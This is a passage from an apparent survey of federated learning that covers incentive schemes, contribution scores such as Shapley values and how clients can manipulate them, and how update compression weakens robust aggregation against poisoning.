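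False alarms will also affect clients with unusual data the most. Suppose the server wrongly flags such a client 25% of the time. With the original deposit of 5 and *q* = 0.3, the client has an expected payoff of 0.5 from honest work and 2 from cheating.

Payment is much less effective against sabotage. Suppose poisoning takes as much effort as honest training and brings the attacker an outside gain *B* if the server misses it. The condition becomes (*q* − *r*)(*p* + *D*) ≥ (1 − *q*)*B*. At *q* = 0.3, a gain of 3 is enough to make the attack worthwhile. If the gain is 1,000, the server must catch more than 99% of attacks. It could instead increase *p* + *D*, but then it would have to pay every honest client more to cover the false alarms. A system with good incentives therefore still needs robust aggregation.

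### Auctions, contracts, deposits and reputation

Many payment schemes come from economics. In a reverse auction, which Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe as the most common type in federated learning, clients state a price for an update and the server accepts the lowest bids. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction bases each payment on the client's effect on the other participants, not on its own bid, so clients gain nothing by lying about their costs. Neither auction checks that the winner did the work. A client that plans to send a disguised copy of the old model has almost no costs and can underbid honest clients.

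Contract theory deals with a server that does not know its clients' costs or the quality of their data, and so ties rewards to performance. In a Stackelberg game, the server announces its terms first and the clients respond. Javaherian, Turney and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Federated Learning with Stackelberg Game Modeling*. The server sets a factor γ between 0 and 1, and each client chooses τ, the number of passes it makes over its data. The client's payoff is γωτ − *c*τ², where ω is a measure of its contribution, and this is highest at

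$$\tau^*=\frac{\gamma\,\omega}{2c}$$

With γ = 0.8, ω = 0.9 and *c* = 0.06, the client makes six passes, or three if its cost doubles. This is provably the client's best response, but the formula for the server's best γ includes the clients' costs, which a real server would rarely know. The measure ω is also easy to exploit. It rises as the client's model gets closer to the shared one, so a free rider that returns the shared model unchanged gets the highest possible score.

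A reputation works much like a deposit, because a client with a good record has future income to lose. It requires no money in advance, which suits phone owners, but it fails if a client with a bad record can return under a new name. Requiring a deposit for each new name discourages fake accounts but excludes honest clients who cannot afford one. In both cases, clients must trust whoever decides whether they have cheated.

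### Better models for larger contributors

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a reward that needs no money, called accuracy shaping. Up to the amount of data a client would have collected alone, it receives only the accuracy its own data would produce. Beyond that, each extra data point earns it slightly more accuracy than the point costs, until it qualifies for the model trained on everyone's data. In the illustration with ten clients, each would contribute 261 points:

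| Arrangement | Total data shared | Accuracy | Each client's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client trains alone | None | 75.0% | 65 |
| All contribute 100 points without cheating | 1,000 | 88.7% | 79 |
| Everyone gets the same model and acts in its own interest | 100 | 75.0% | 65 to 75 |
| Accuracy shaping | About 2,610 | 91.1% | 65 |

No other scheme collects more data while leaving every client at least as well off as it would be alone. All clients receive the full model, so the server never has to carry out its threat to give out worse ones. But the clients are no better off than if they had stayed out. The entire benefit goes to the people who use the model, because it is more accurate. When a task is too expensive for any one client, it is also possible that nobody contributes, because there is no shared data to gain in return. The operator can prevent this by committing some data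 of its own.

The main proof requires the server to know, or at least be able to verify, each client's cost, because clients otherwise have reason to exaggerate it. If one of the ten clients claimed twice its true cost, it could contribute 169 points where the others contribute 261, and still get a model with 91.0% accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues extend the method to private costs, but the server then has to offer clients better terms to get honest answers. They also assume all the data are genuine, and say real systems would need a way to verify this.

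### Keeping competitors honest

Companies competing for the same customers may want to harm each other's models as well as free ride. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies clients that gain both when their own model improves and when their competitors' models get worse. In the simplest version, *N* clients each send an estimate of some quantity, and the server returns the average. A client can distort its estimate and then remove the distortion from the average it gets back. It harms its competitors without harming itself, so it always has a reason to distort more, and collaboration becomes useless.

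The outcome is less extreme if clients limit their distortions to avoid suspicion. Suppose each of ten clients adds noise as large as the natural error in its own estimate. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, each client's squared error is then about 18% of what it would be if it worked alone, compared with 10% if all were honest.

Their remedy is a penalty of *C* times the squared distance between a client's estimate and the average. The server shares out each penalty equally among the other clients. With ten clients, noise with a variance of 100 raises each competitor's squared error by 100/10², or 1. It raises the cheat's own net penalty by 80*C*. Cheating therefore stops paying once *C* is above 1/80, or in general when

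$$C>\frac{1}{(N-1)^2-1}$$

Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning no client gains by cheating while the others are honest. Honest clients pay nothing on average. Joining is better than working alone as long as clients care enough about their own accuracy and not just about harming competitors.

A version without money sends noisier answers to clients whose estimates look suspicious. The original proof contained an error, which the researchers found while using a language model to try to formalise their results in Lean, a proof-checking language. A client that ignores the server's answer is not harmed when that answer gets worse, so it can distort the estimates it sends without limit. The corrected theorem assumes that every client relies on the shared answer at least a little.

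For full model training, the theory covers random noise on well-behaved problems, but not attacks like PoisonedFL that push the model in a consistent direction. In an experiment on handwritten characters from 3,597 writers, a third of the writers added noise. At a high noise level, this raised the model's loss by 0.042, which the cheats counted as a gain. A penalty weight of 0.00005 made adding this noise unprofitable. At four times that weight, 90% of honest writers still paid less than 0.006 over all of training. Aggregating updates by their median did not remove the motive to cheat, because cheats could do as much damage by adding more noise.

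The penalty is hard on unusual clients. In the previous section's example, five honest clients send 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1. The average is 0.6, so the fifth client pays a net 2.4*C* and each of the others receives 0.6*C*. Each client's payments average zero only because the theory assumes that no client knows in advance whether it will be the outlier. A client that expects to be one may leave, and the model then loses data it particularly needs. Dorner and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for firms with similar data. The method also does not stop free riding, because a client that copies the previous round's average may well be closer to the new average than an honest client is, and would then earn money.

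### Paying for tested updates

*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that pays clients only for updates that pass a test. The server measures the loss of each client's model on 200 private examples. If the loss is below 2.5, the server pays the client 10 and uses the update. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the update. Honest training costs 2, so an honest client gains on average if it passes more than 20% of the time, while a poisoner that always fails loses 2 per round.

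The tests used 100 clients with differing data. Malicious clients gave every image the label of the next class. Final accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset and malicious share | Plain averaging | Krum | Payment mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, 50% | 43.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30% | 80.7% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50% | 35.4% | 0.3% | 80.7% |

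Krum's guarantee does not hold when 50% of clients are malicious. Krum scored 0.3%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, so it had probably selected a poisoned model that had learned the shifted labels.

The experiment shows that the test filters out crude poisoning, but it provides little evidence that the scheme deters attackers. The simulated attackers kept attacking however much they lost, and the proof assumes that attackers want only the payment. The scheme also rewards free riding. Once the shared model is reasonably accurate, a client can return it unchanged, pass the test and keep the 2 that honest clients spend on training. The threshold is very loose. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a model that gives all ten classes equal probability scores about 2.3 and passes.

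### Paying for less privacy noise

Some clients train honestly but hide their data by adding a lot of noise to their updates. Under local differential privacy, a parameter ε limits how much an update can reveal. A higher ε means less noise and less privacy. Each client would like the others to add little noise while it adds a lot.

In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Pagoti, Sinha and Sural (2025) give clients tokens for adding less noise. Clients must spend these tokens to get the new model. The server chooses a target ε and sets the number of tokens required so that a client that meets the target earns just enough. Tokens soon expire, and clients may not train on an old model, so a client that adds too much noise has to drop out. A client that adds less noise than necessary gives up privacy without gaining anything. Every client that takes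 part therefore chooses exactly the target, and stays only while it values the model's next improvement more than the privacy it loses.

Improvements shrink as training continues, so an ambitious target eventually leads every client to leave. In simulations with three clients, all of them left after round 10 when ε was 25 and at round 42 when it was 17, but they stayed to the end when it was 15. These times depend on value and cost curves that the researchers chose. Alternating between two groups of five clients helped, because each client gained two rounds of improvement for one round's loss of privacy. At ε = 20, alternating kept training going to the end, whereas training collapsed at round 28 when all ten clients took part in every round.

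The server does not need to know the clients' privacy costs, but it must trust them to report truthfully how much noise they add. Pagoti and colleagues argue that lying would only give the client a worse model. Yet they also assume that the model's value does not change when one client adds less noise. If that is true, the value would probably change little when one client secretly adds more, and that client would lose almost nothing by lying. Even the sustainable target offers little formal privacy, because at ε = 15 an output can be more than three million times as likely with one input as with another.

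### Gaming the score and chains of exits

Clients may also raise the score that determines their reward without making the model more useful. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, using 30 clients and the ten kinds of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. The public score covered only five kinds. When 30% of clients trained only on those five and fitted their models to the public test images, the score rose from 86.8% to 97.2%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.8%, but accuracy on the other five kinds fell from 89.8% to 86.2%. An operator who saw only the public score and overall accuracy would think the system had improved.

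In simulations, the benefit to users fell from 0.95 to about 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1, when 30% of clients gamed the score. The results suggest that penalties alone may recover little of this loss, since making them five times as strong raised the benefit only from 0.316 to 0.340. Relying less on the public score narrowed the gap between score and benefit, but it also reduced participation from 67% to 60% and made the benefit slightly smaller. Penalties must be strong enough to deter gaming without discouraging useful cooperation. Kim and colleagues conclude that the lower limit on their strength never exceeds the upper one, but their proof leaves open the possibility that there is no workable strength between the two.

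Participation can also collapse when each departure prompts another. In a model by Kim and colleagues, each client decides whether to join the next round based on how many took part in the last. Suppose ten clients need at least 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 participants to make joining worthwhile. All ten stay as long as everyone does. If the least demanding client goes bankrupt, only nine remain, so the client that needs ten leaves. That leaves eight, so the client that needs nine leaves, and so on until nobody is left. Such chains cannot happen if any drop in participation causes a smaller drop in the next round. Kim and colleagues propose switching to safer rules when warning signs appear, but their proof assumes that those rules would keep participation up.

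Groups of clients may also leave together, which researchers study with coalition games. Suppose the five clients have true values of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1, and each wants to estimate its own value from a measurement with an error variance of 1. If all five share one average, the four similar clients each have an expected squared error of 0.36, compared with 0.25 if they average without the fifth. The fifth client's expected squared error is 2.76 in the group and 1 alone, so all five prefer to split. If the measurement variance is 5, the four similar clients each have an expected squared error of 1.16 with the fifth and 1.25 without it, while the fifth has 3.56 in the group and 5 alone, so all five stay. Clients with little or noisy data therefore have more reason to accept partners who differ from them.

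### How realistic the assumptions are

People may not reach an honest equilibrium even when one exists. Dorner and colleagues adapted their penalties from peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their ratings predict other people's. They cite a 2014 experiment in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies although an honest equilibrium existed. Kim and colleagues simulated clients with fixed strategies, so their results do not show how people would learn to exploit a new rule.

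Most of the proofs also treat each client as a separate participant. Under the penalty for competitors, one company in a group of ten pays a net 80*C* to shift the average by 1, if the honest estimates are identical. If it controls two of the ten clients and splits the distortion between them, it pays about 27*C*. If it controls five, the average lies halfway between its estimates and the honest ones, and it pays nothing. Dorner and colleagues expect their method to withstand small coalitions but have not proved it. A scheme that pays for each update is even simpler to exploit with fake accounts, since every account can return the same unchanged model.

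Finally, the server must see each client's update to run the test on 200 examples or apply the penalty for distance, and secure aggregation prevents this. Privacy noise can also make gaming more harmful. When Kim and colleagues added noise to the updates, a moderate amount made little difference, but the largest amount increased the accuracy lost on the neglected kinds of clothing from 5.4 to 6.3 percentage points.

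## Measuring each client's contribution, and how the scores can be manipulated

A server that pays clients by results needs a contribution score, an estimate of how much each client improved the model. The server cannot inspect the clients' data, so it usually tests models built from different clients' updates. A client's value depends on what the others contribute, so different scoring methods can rank the same clients differently. A client that knows the method may also be able to raise its score without contributing more.

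### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Suppose three clients could train models of the following quality, alone or together, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Clients | None | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 85 |

A client's leave-one-out score is how much the model's quality falls when that client is left out of the full group. Without A, quality falls from 85 to 80, so A scores 5. B also scores 5, and C scores 15. C has the weakest model but the highest score, because A and B have similar data and can largely replace each other. The scores add up to only 25, although the group produced a model with a quality of 85. If the server divides a budget in proportion to these scores, C receives 60% of it.

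The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and dates from 1953, also counts what a client adds to smaller groups. It is the average amount that a client adds over every order in which the clients could join:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 10 | 15 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 60 | 15 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 5 | 50 |
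| C, B, A | 5 | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 28.3 | 28.3 | 28.3 |

C's weaker model and its more distinctive data happen to cancel out, so all three clients earn the same. In general, if *N* is the set of *n* clients and *v*(*S*) is the quality of the model that a group *S* produces, client *i*'s Shapley value is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

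The Shapley value is the only formula that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the value of the full group, clients with identical effects get identical scores, a client that never adds anything gets zero, and scores from two quality measures can be added together. Researchers therefore treat it as the standard of fairness and judge methods that need less computation by how closely they match it.

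A fair formula can still be easy to exploit. Suppose A opens a second account with a copy of its data. No group's model improves, but A's two accounts now score 18.75 each, or 37.5 together, while B falls to 22.1 and C to 25.4. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) cites research in which Shapley rewards gave clients a reason to split up their data, which made the shared model worse. Under leave-one-out, both of A's accounts would instead score zero, because the model loses nothing when either one leaves. Two honest hospitals with the same kinds of patients could also score close to zero.

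### What the scores cost and what data they need

To compute an exact Shapley value, the clients would have to train a model from scratch for every possible group of clients. With *n* clients there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> groups, which is 1,024 for ten clients and more than a million for 20.

*A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (2020) avoids retraining by scoring each round separately, with a measure called the federated Shapley value. The server tests models built from different combinations of the updates it already has, and divides the round's improvement among the clients that took part. It then adds up each client's scores over all rounds. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) warns that this can be unfair. A client scores zero in any round when the server does not select it, so two clients with identical data can finish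 with different scores.

Round-by-round scores can be very accurate when every client takes part in every round. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) compared them with exact Shapley values for nine clients on four image datasets. The rank correlation was between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 means that both methods put the clients in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. For leave-one-out scores, the correlation was between 0.48 and 0.75.

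Testing the combinations still takes a lot of computing time. *GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in an experiment with ten clients, it took about 98.5% of the time needed to compute round-by-round scores. Their method, GTG, reduces the number of tests in three ways. It skips rounds in which the model barely improved. It tests only a sample of the possible joining orders, chosen so that each client comes early equally often. It also stops working through an order once the remaining clients can add very little. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a newer sampling method for the same purpose.

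Similarity-based scores need no tests. The server measures the angle between a client's update and the combined update, and gives a higher score for a smaller angle. This assumes that a useful client resembles the group. Liu and colleagues object that when clients' data differ, clients with complementary knowledge tend to be more valuable than those with similar knowledge. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues support this objection with their finding that the rank correlation between similarity scores and round-by-round Shapley scores was between 0.00 and 0.21.

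| Score | Models the server must test | Validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 2<sup>*n*</sup>, each trained separately | Required |
| Round-by-round Shapley | Up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of updates per round | Required |
| GTG | A sample of those combinations | Required |
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 per round | Required |
| Similarity | None | Not required |

Validation data are examples that the server keeps for testing. They need to represent everyone the model will serve, but collecting them may be at least as hard for the server as collecting the clean dataset that FLTrust requires. Their content also determines who gets paid. If a hospital contributes records of a rare disease and the validation data contain no such cases, the hospital's score will not reflect the benefit to those patients.

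Some systems rely on clients to report scores because secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Only the client can calculate its own leave-one-out score, and it has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose a score called Everybody-Else, which uses only the reports of the other clients. In the example with A, B and C, it gives each client 28.3, the same as the Shapley value. A client cannot directly change its own score, but it can lower its competitors' scores by reporting false values. In a test with six clients, each client's reports accounted for between 13% and 31% of every other client's score. Everybody-Else also rewards free riders. In one of the researchers' examples, a client that adds nothing to any group receives a quarter of the reward.

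In *TRIP-Shapley*, Anada, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) address false reports in training without a central server. A coordinator compares different clients' reports about the same client and corrects those that stand out. This reduced exaggeration in the two attacks they tested, but it requires an honest majority among each client and its neighbours, and they excluded attackers with several identities.

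### How the aggregation rule changes the scores

Researchers have mostly tested contribution scores with plain averaging, although a system that expects attacks would use a robust rule. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, examined how much the rule matters. They simulated five clients training on CIFAR-10 and repeated each experiment ten times. They compared GTG with a similarity score called ADP under five aggregation rules:

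- Plain averaging.
- FedProx, which keeps local training close to the shared model.
- FedNova, which corrects for clients doing different amounts of local work.
- Krum.
- Zeno, which tests each update on trusted data and averages the best ones.

They scaled the scores to add up to 1, so an average client scores 0.2.

In one experiment, the fifth client trained on false labels and the other four were honest:

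| Rule | ADP, attacker | ADP, honest clients | GTG, attacker | GTG, honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.188 | 0.203 | 0.192 | 0.191 to 0.222 |
| Krum | 0.173 | 0.200 to 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.194 to 0.207 |
| Zeno | 0.172 | 0.206 to 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.186 to 0.209 |

ADP ranked the attacker last every time. GTG gave the attacker a higher score under both robust rules than under plain averaging, and under Zeno its score was the highest of the five clients. Pejo and colleagues explain that the robust rules had already suppressed the attacker's update, so including it in a group did little harm.

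However, GTG scores in this experiment typically varied by about 0.04 between repeated runs, which is more than the attacker gained. The result therefore shows that GTG failed to single out the attacker, but not that robust rules reliably raise an attacker's score. The variation is also a problem in itself, because if the average score is 0.2, a client's payment could easily change by a fifth between runs for reasons unrelated to its data.

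ADP and GTG also ranked honest clients differently. Under plain averaging, a client with 51% of the data scored 0.556 on ADP and 0.187 on GTG, while a client with 6% scored 0.054 and 0.198. Pejo and colleagues conclude that ADP mainly measures quantity and GTG quality. But all five GTG scores were so close together that GTG may have been unable to distinguish these clients. The client with most of the data had the lowest GTG score under plain averaging and the highest under FedProx.

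In another experiment, the share of random labels rose in equal steps from none for the first client to all for the fifth. ADP ranked the clients correctly under plain averaging, with scores from 0.215 down to 0.173. GTG gave its highest score, 0.218, to the client with 75% random labels. ADP also failed under Krum, giving the two clients with the worst labels 0.219 and 0.212 and the client with perfect labels 0.188. A similarity score used with Krum rewards clients for resembling whichever client Krum selected. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum selected poorly because nearly all the clients had some bad labels.

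### Raising one's own score or lowering a rival's

Pejo and colleagues also tested deliberate manipulation of GTG and leave-one-out, this time with plain averaging only. One of the five clients tried either to raise its own score or to lower a particular rival's. These were the average changes in the third round on ADULT, a dataset of census records:

| Clients' data | Score | Attacker's gain | Rival's loss |
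|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Leave-one-out | 0.0008 (214%) | 0.0014, not significant |
| Similar | GTG | 0.0023 (103%) | 0.0011, not significant |
| Different | Leave-one-out | 0.0016 (210%) | 0.0275 |
| Different | GTG | 0.0237 (58%) | 0.0404 |

The percentages are largest for leave-one-out because its scores start close to zero. When the attacker repeated the manipulation in every round, its leave-one-out score rose by more than 2,000% with similar data and 3,800% with different data, while its GTG score rose by 236% and 39%, respectively. Attacks on a rival worked better when clients' data differed, because an update could then harm one client without affecting the others as much. On Fashion-MNIST, these attacks reduced the rival's score even when clients had similar data.

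These attackers knew the server's validation data and saw the other clients' updates before sending their own. They needed the full validation set to raise their own score, but only 1–3% of it to lower a rival's. A client would not normally see other clients' updates, but one that also ran the server might. Pejo and colleagues call this a hypothetical worst case and leave open whether the attacks would work with substitute data or estimated updates.

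Attacking a rival also lowered the attacker's own score, always by more than the rival's, and was easy to notice because repeated attacks made the model's error grow out of control. It is harder to object when a client raises its own score, because the manipulated update improved the model on the agreed test. Pejo and colleagues say that the client "does deserve the elevated score". That is true only if the test measures everything users need, which the public score in Kim and colleagues' clothing experiment did not.

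An earlier attack, studied in *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024), needed much less information. A client with poor data skips most of its training and sends updates that resemble its prediction of the next shared model, without access to the validation data or the other clients' updates. The attack worked against five scoring methods, three of which used validation data, including a Shapley method and leave-one-out. In one test on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, the client rose from last of ten clients to second. In another, on CIFAR-10 with a similarity score, its share of the total credit rose from 4.5% to 19.6%.

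The operator would have had little sign of the attack. The model's accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points compared with training without an attack, and it sometimes rose because the client was no longer sending updates from poor data. Xu and colleagues tried five detection methods, including versions of Krum and the trimmed mean. In most tests, these identified the malicious client in at most one round out of 60, compared with one in ten for random guessing. Most of the methods look for updates far from the rest, but ACE's updates are close to the others.

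### Scores that reward honest data

Clients can also manipulate their scores after the main model is finished, when the server asks them to retrain on parts of their data so that it can value each part. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) showed that a client can profit by using data other than what the server requested.

When the ordinary Shapley value is calculated block by block, a client has a reason to improve some test models and spoil others. Suppose three clients each divide their data into four blocks, so client A holds a third of all the blocks. If the server tests a model trained on one of A's blocks and five of the others', A has supplied only a sixth of the training blocks. A benefits if this model performs badly, because its missing blocks then appear more valuable. In a test where A supplies more than a third of the blocks,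 it benefits from a good result.

Zheng and colleagues ran 90 experiments with three clients, one of which cheated. When clients held the same kinds of records about different apartments, the cheat's Shapley value rose by 139% and the other clients' total fell by 70%. The increase was 106% when clients held different information about the same people, and 210% when both the people and some of the information differed. Leave-one-out scores rose by 5,500% to 53,000%, again from a base near zero. The false scores also led the server to choose worse data. With the apartment records, a model trained on the two top-ranked blocks was 89.9% accurate before the attack and 83.5% accurate after it.

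Their remedy, Truth-Shapley, first calculates each client's Shapley value using only models trained on clients' complete datasets, then divides that value among the client's blocks. In the example with A, B and C, A's score rises with the quality of every model that includes A, so A never gains by making one worse. Zheng and colleagues proved that honest reporting then maximises the score a client can expect and minimises the total it can expect the other clients to receive. They also proved that if a truthful score is linear, like the Shapley value, and shares out the model's full value, it must depend only on complete datasets.

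The proof assumes that each client expects its complete, genuine dataset to produce a better model than anything else it could submit, given what it thinks the others will report. This may not hold for a client that knows the validation data, which could expect to do better by submitting data chosen to match them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover a client that wants to poison the model as well as earn a reward.

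In the experiments, the attack did not change Truth-Shapley scores. This confirms the mathematics, but the simulated cheats could only use more of their own data than requested or spoil it, and neither tactic benefits a client under Truth-Shapley. Creating copied accounts would still benefit a client, because each client's total is an ordinary Shapley value. Truth-Shapley also requires a great deal of retraining, since the number of models doubles with each additional client. A server can avoid this attack by building its test models from stored updates instead of asking clients to retrain, but it remains exposed to attacks like ACE.

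### Why payment and detection need different scores

A federated learning system should pay clients according to how much they improve the model, and check separately whether they broke the rules. An honest client may add nothing because another client has the same data. A client that plants a backdoor may also train on plenty of useful data, and would then receive full payment under a score based on accuracy.

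The experiments by Pejo and colleagues show the conflict between paying clients fairly and detecting bad ones. GTG follows a principle that suits payment, but it gave a client with false labels about as much as everyone else. ADP detected that client reliably, but if used to set payments, it would have given 56% of the budget to the client with 51% of the data, regardless of the quality of its records. It would also underpay clients with unusual knowledge. ACE also limits ADP's use as a detector, because a cheat can send an update that closely resembles the group's.

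Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 study, found the opposite. Their test also involved one client with false labels, but round-by-round Shapley scores ranked this attacker last more often than similarity scores did. They calculated the Shapley scores from every combination of updates, while GTG uses a sample, which may explain part of the difference. In both studies, the honest clients had similar data, which should make an attacker easier to spot. Neither result shows how well the scores would separate an attacker from an honest client with unusual data.

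Some researchers still want to use one score for both purposes. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) argues that a suitable score should reward informative clients and reduce the influence of noisy or malicious ones. This can work when clients make honest mistakes. When Jaramillo Velez and colleagues gave nine clients increasing shares of random labels, weighting updates by contribution score produced a better model than plain averaging. But those clients were not trying to deceive the server, and a client that can inflate such a score gains both money and influence over the model.

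Even without cheating, a score based on accuracy omits much of what makes a model useful. Pejo's 2026 study used GTG to score clients on three other qualities as well:

- Fairness, meaning that the model gives a particular result equally often for different groups of people.
- Reliability, meaning that random noise in the input rarely changes the model's answer.
- Resilience, meaning that the model withstands inputs altered on purpose to deceive it.

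The experiments used census records, small photographs and film reviews, with 4 or 20 clients. Pejo concludes that the other scores are largely independent of the accuracy score, because most of the rank correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. About a third were outside that range, all in experiments with four clients. The strongest was −0.39, between accuracy and resilience on photographs when clients' data differed, so the clients that helped accuracy most tended to help resilience least. During training on photographs, accuracy rose while reliability and resilience fell from about 0.9 to between 0.05 and 0.3. Paying for accuracy alone could therefore reward clients for making a model easier to fool.

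The correlations close to zero are weaker evidence. With 20 clients, each has little effect on the model, so random variation could hide a real relationship between the scores. None of the four scores measures intent. A low resilience score means that a client's update made the model easier to deceive, which could result from a deliberate attack or from ordinary training on honest data.

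## How compressing updates weakens robust aggregation

The robust rules and contribution scores described so far mostly depend on the server receiving each client's full update. For a model with 11 million 32-bit parameters, each update is 44 MB, so a client uploads about 13 GB over 300 rounds. Many systems therefore compress updates. Compression adds errors to honest updates, which can make malicious ones harder to detect.

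### Three ways to compress an update

In random sparsification, a client sends only *k* of its *d* values, chosen at random. The server multiplies each by *d*/*k* and treats the rest as zero, so the result equals the client's full update on average. If the client sends a tenth of the values, they take up 4.4 MB. The server also needs their positions, which the client can mark with one bit per parameter, adding about 1.4 MB.

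In top-*k* selection, a client sends the *k* largest values. This loses less information, but the result is biased because small values may never be sent. Error feedback corrects the bias. In a common version, the server keeps a running copy of each client's gradient, and the client sends the largest differences between its current gradient and that copy. Suppose a client's gradient stays at (3, 1) and the client can send one value per round. It first sends the 3. The remaining difference is (0, 1), so it sends the 1 in the next round.

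Quantisation keeps every value but stores each in fewer bits. For example, a client can round 0.4 to 1 with 70% probability and to −1 with 30% probability. The average is still 0.4, but the rounded value takes one bit instead of 32. Rounding every value this way shrinks the whole update to about 1.4 MB.

The size of the error differs greatly between methods. Write *g* for a client's gradient and $\tilde g$ for the server's reconstruction of it. Random sparsification gives

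$$\mathbb{E}\|\tilde g-g\|^2=\left(\frac{d}{k}-1\right)\|g\|^2$$

When a client sends a tenth of its values, the expected squared error is nine times the squared length of the gradient. With top-*k* selection, the squared error is at most 0.9 times the squared length, but without error feedback it does not average out over clients or rounds.

### How compression makes honest clients disagree

Suppose ten honest clients all have the value 1 for some parameter, and each independently sends a random tenth of its values. On average, one client sends this value, which the server scales up to 10, and the other nine count as 0. Over many rounds, the plain average comes out at 1. The median, however, is almost always 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end whenever only one client has sent the value. Both defences then treat the honest value as an outlier and ignore it. A malicious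 client's −10 would also look no more extreme than an honest client's 10.

The same problem appears in the general theory. Suppose 16 of 20 clients are honest and have identical data. Without compression, their updates match, so a robust rule returns the exact gradient. If each client sends an independent random tenth of its values, compression makes the updates heterogeneous even though the data are identical, and their expected variance is about 8.4 times the squared length of the gradient. Even the best possible rule, with a κ of 1/3, may make a squared error 2.8 times the squared length of the gradient, which is enough to cancel all progress.

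According to *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), work on an earlier method, BROADCAST, found that simply combining compression with robust aggregation can harm the aggregation, because compression adds noise. Most later methods try to reduce that noise. *Compression Footprints* proposes using the pattern of information lost in compression as evidence of poisoning.

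### A shared mask and momentum at the server

RoSDHB, the method that Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2026, makes all clients send the same random selection of values. One round works as follows:

1. The server chooses *k* of the *d* parameters at random. It sends this selection, called a mask, to every client along with the current model.
2. Each honest client computes its gradient and returns the *k* values in order. It does not need to send their positions. Malicious clients can send any *k* values they like.
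3. The server multiplies the values by *d*/*k* and fills the remaining positions with zeros, which gives a reconstructed gradient $\tilde g_i^t$ for each client *i*.
4. The server updates a running average for each client, called its momentum: $m_i^t=\beta m_i^{t-1}+(1-\beta)\tilde g_i^t$.
5. The server applies a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, to these running averages and uses the result to update the model.

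The shared mask solves the problem in the ten-client example. In any round, either all of them send 10 for the parameter or none does, so they still agree and a malicious value stands out. In general, the mask multiplies the expected variance among honest clients by at most *d*/*k*, so a variance of zero before compression remains zero.

But with a shared mask, all clients omit the same values, so the compression error doesn't cancel out in the average, as much of it does when clients choose their values independently. The average of the honest updates keeps the whole error of (*d*/*k* − 1) times its squared length. RoSDHB uses momentum to reduce this error over successive rounds. If β is 0.8, as in the experiments, and the gradient barely changes, momentum reduces the variance of the error to a ninth.

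Momentum also limits where the method can be used, because the server must store a running average for each client and update it in every round. This takes about 1.2 GB of memory for 13 clients and 11 million parameters. For a million phones it would take 88 TB, and the averages would be useless because most phones take part only once.

### What the theory guarantees

Write α for the compression ratio *d*/*k* and *T* for the number of rounds. With *G* and *B* again measuring how much honest clients' gradients differ, Gupta and colleagues proved that the expected squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss is at most of the order of

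$$\frac{1}{1-\kappa B^2}\left(\frac{\alpha}{T}+\kappa G^2\right)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms. The second is the error that remains however long training runs. It does not depend on α, so under this guarantee compression slows training but does not make the final model worse.

If *B* is zero, the number of malicious clients affects only the second term and compression affects only the first. If *B* is above zero, the two effects multiply in the first term. Stronger compression requires smaller steps, so the model needs more rounds, and malicious clients can cancel part of the progress in each round. If κ*B*² is 1/7, the highest value that the theorem allows, shrinking the first term takes a sixth more rounds with malicious clients than without them. For example, 60 rounds without compression would become 70. With a compression ratio of 10, 600 rounds would become 700, so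 malicious clients would add 100 rounds instead of 10.

These figures illustrate the formula and are not predictions. The full theorem multiplies the first term by more than a million, whereas the experiments ran for at most 300 rounds. The theory also assumes that each client computes its gradient on all its data and sends it after a single step. Without the many local steps of federated averaging, training can need ten or more times as many rounds, so tenfold compression might only offset the extra rounds. Gupta and colleagues list multiple local steps and random batches of data as future work.

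### Where the older method has the better bound

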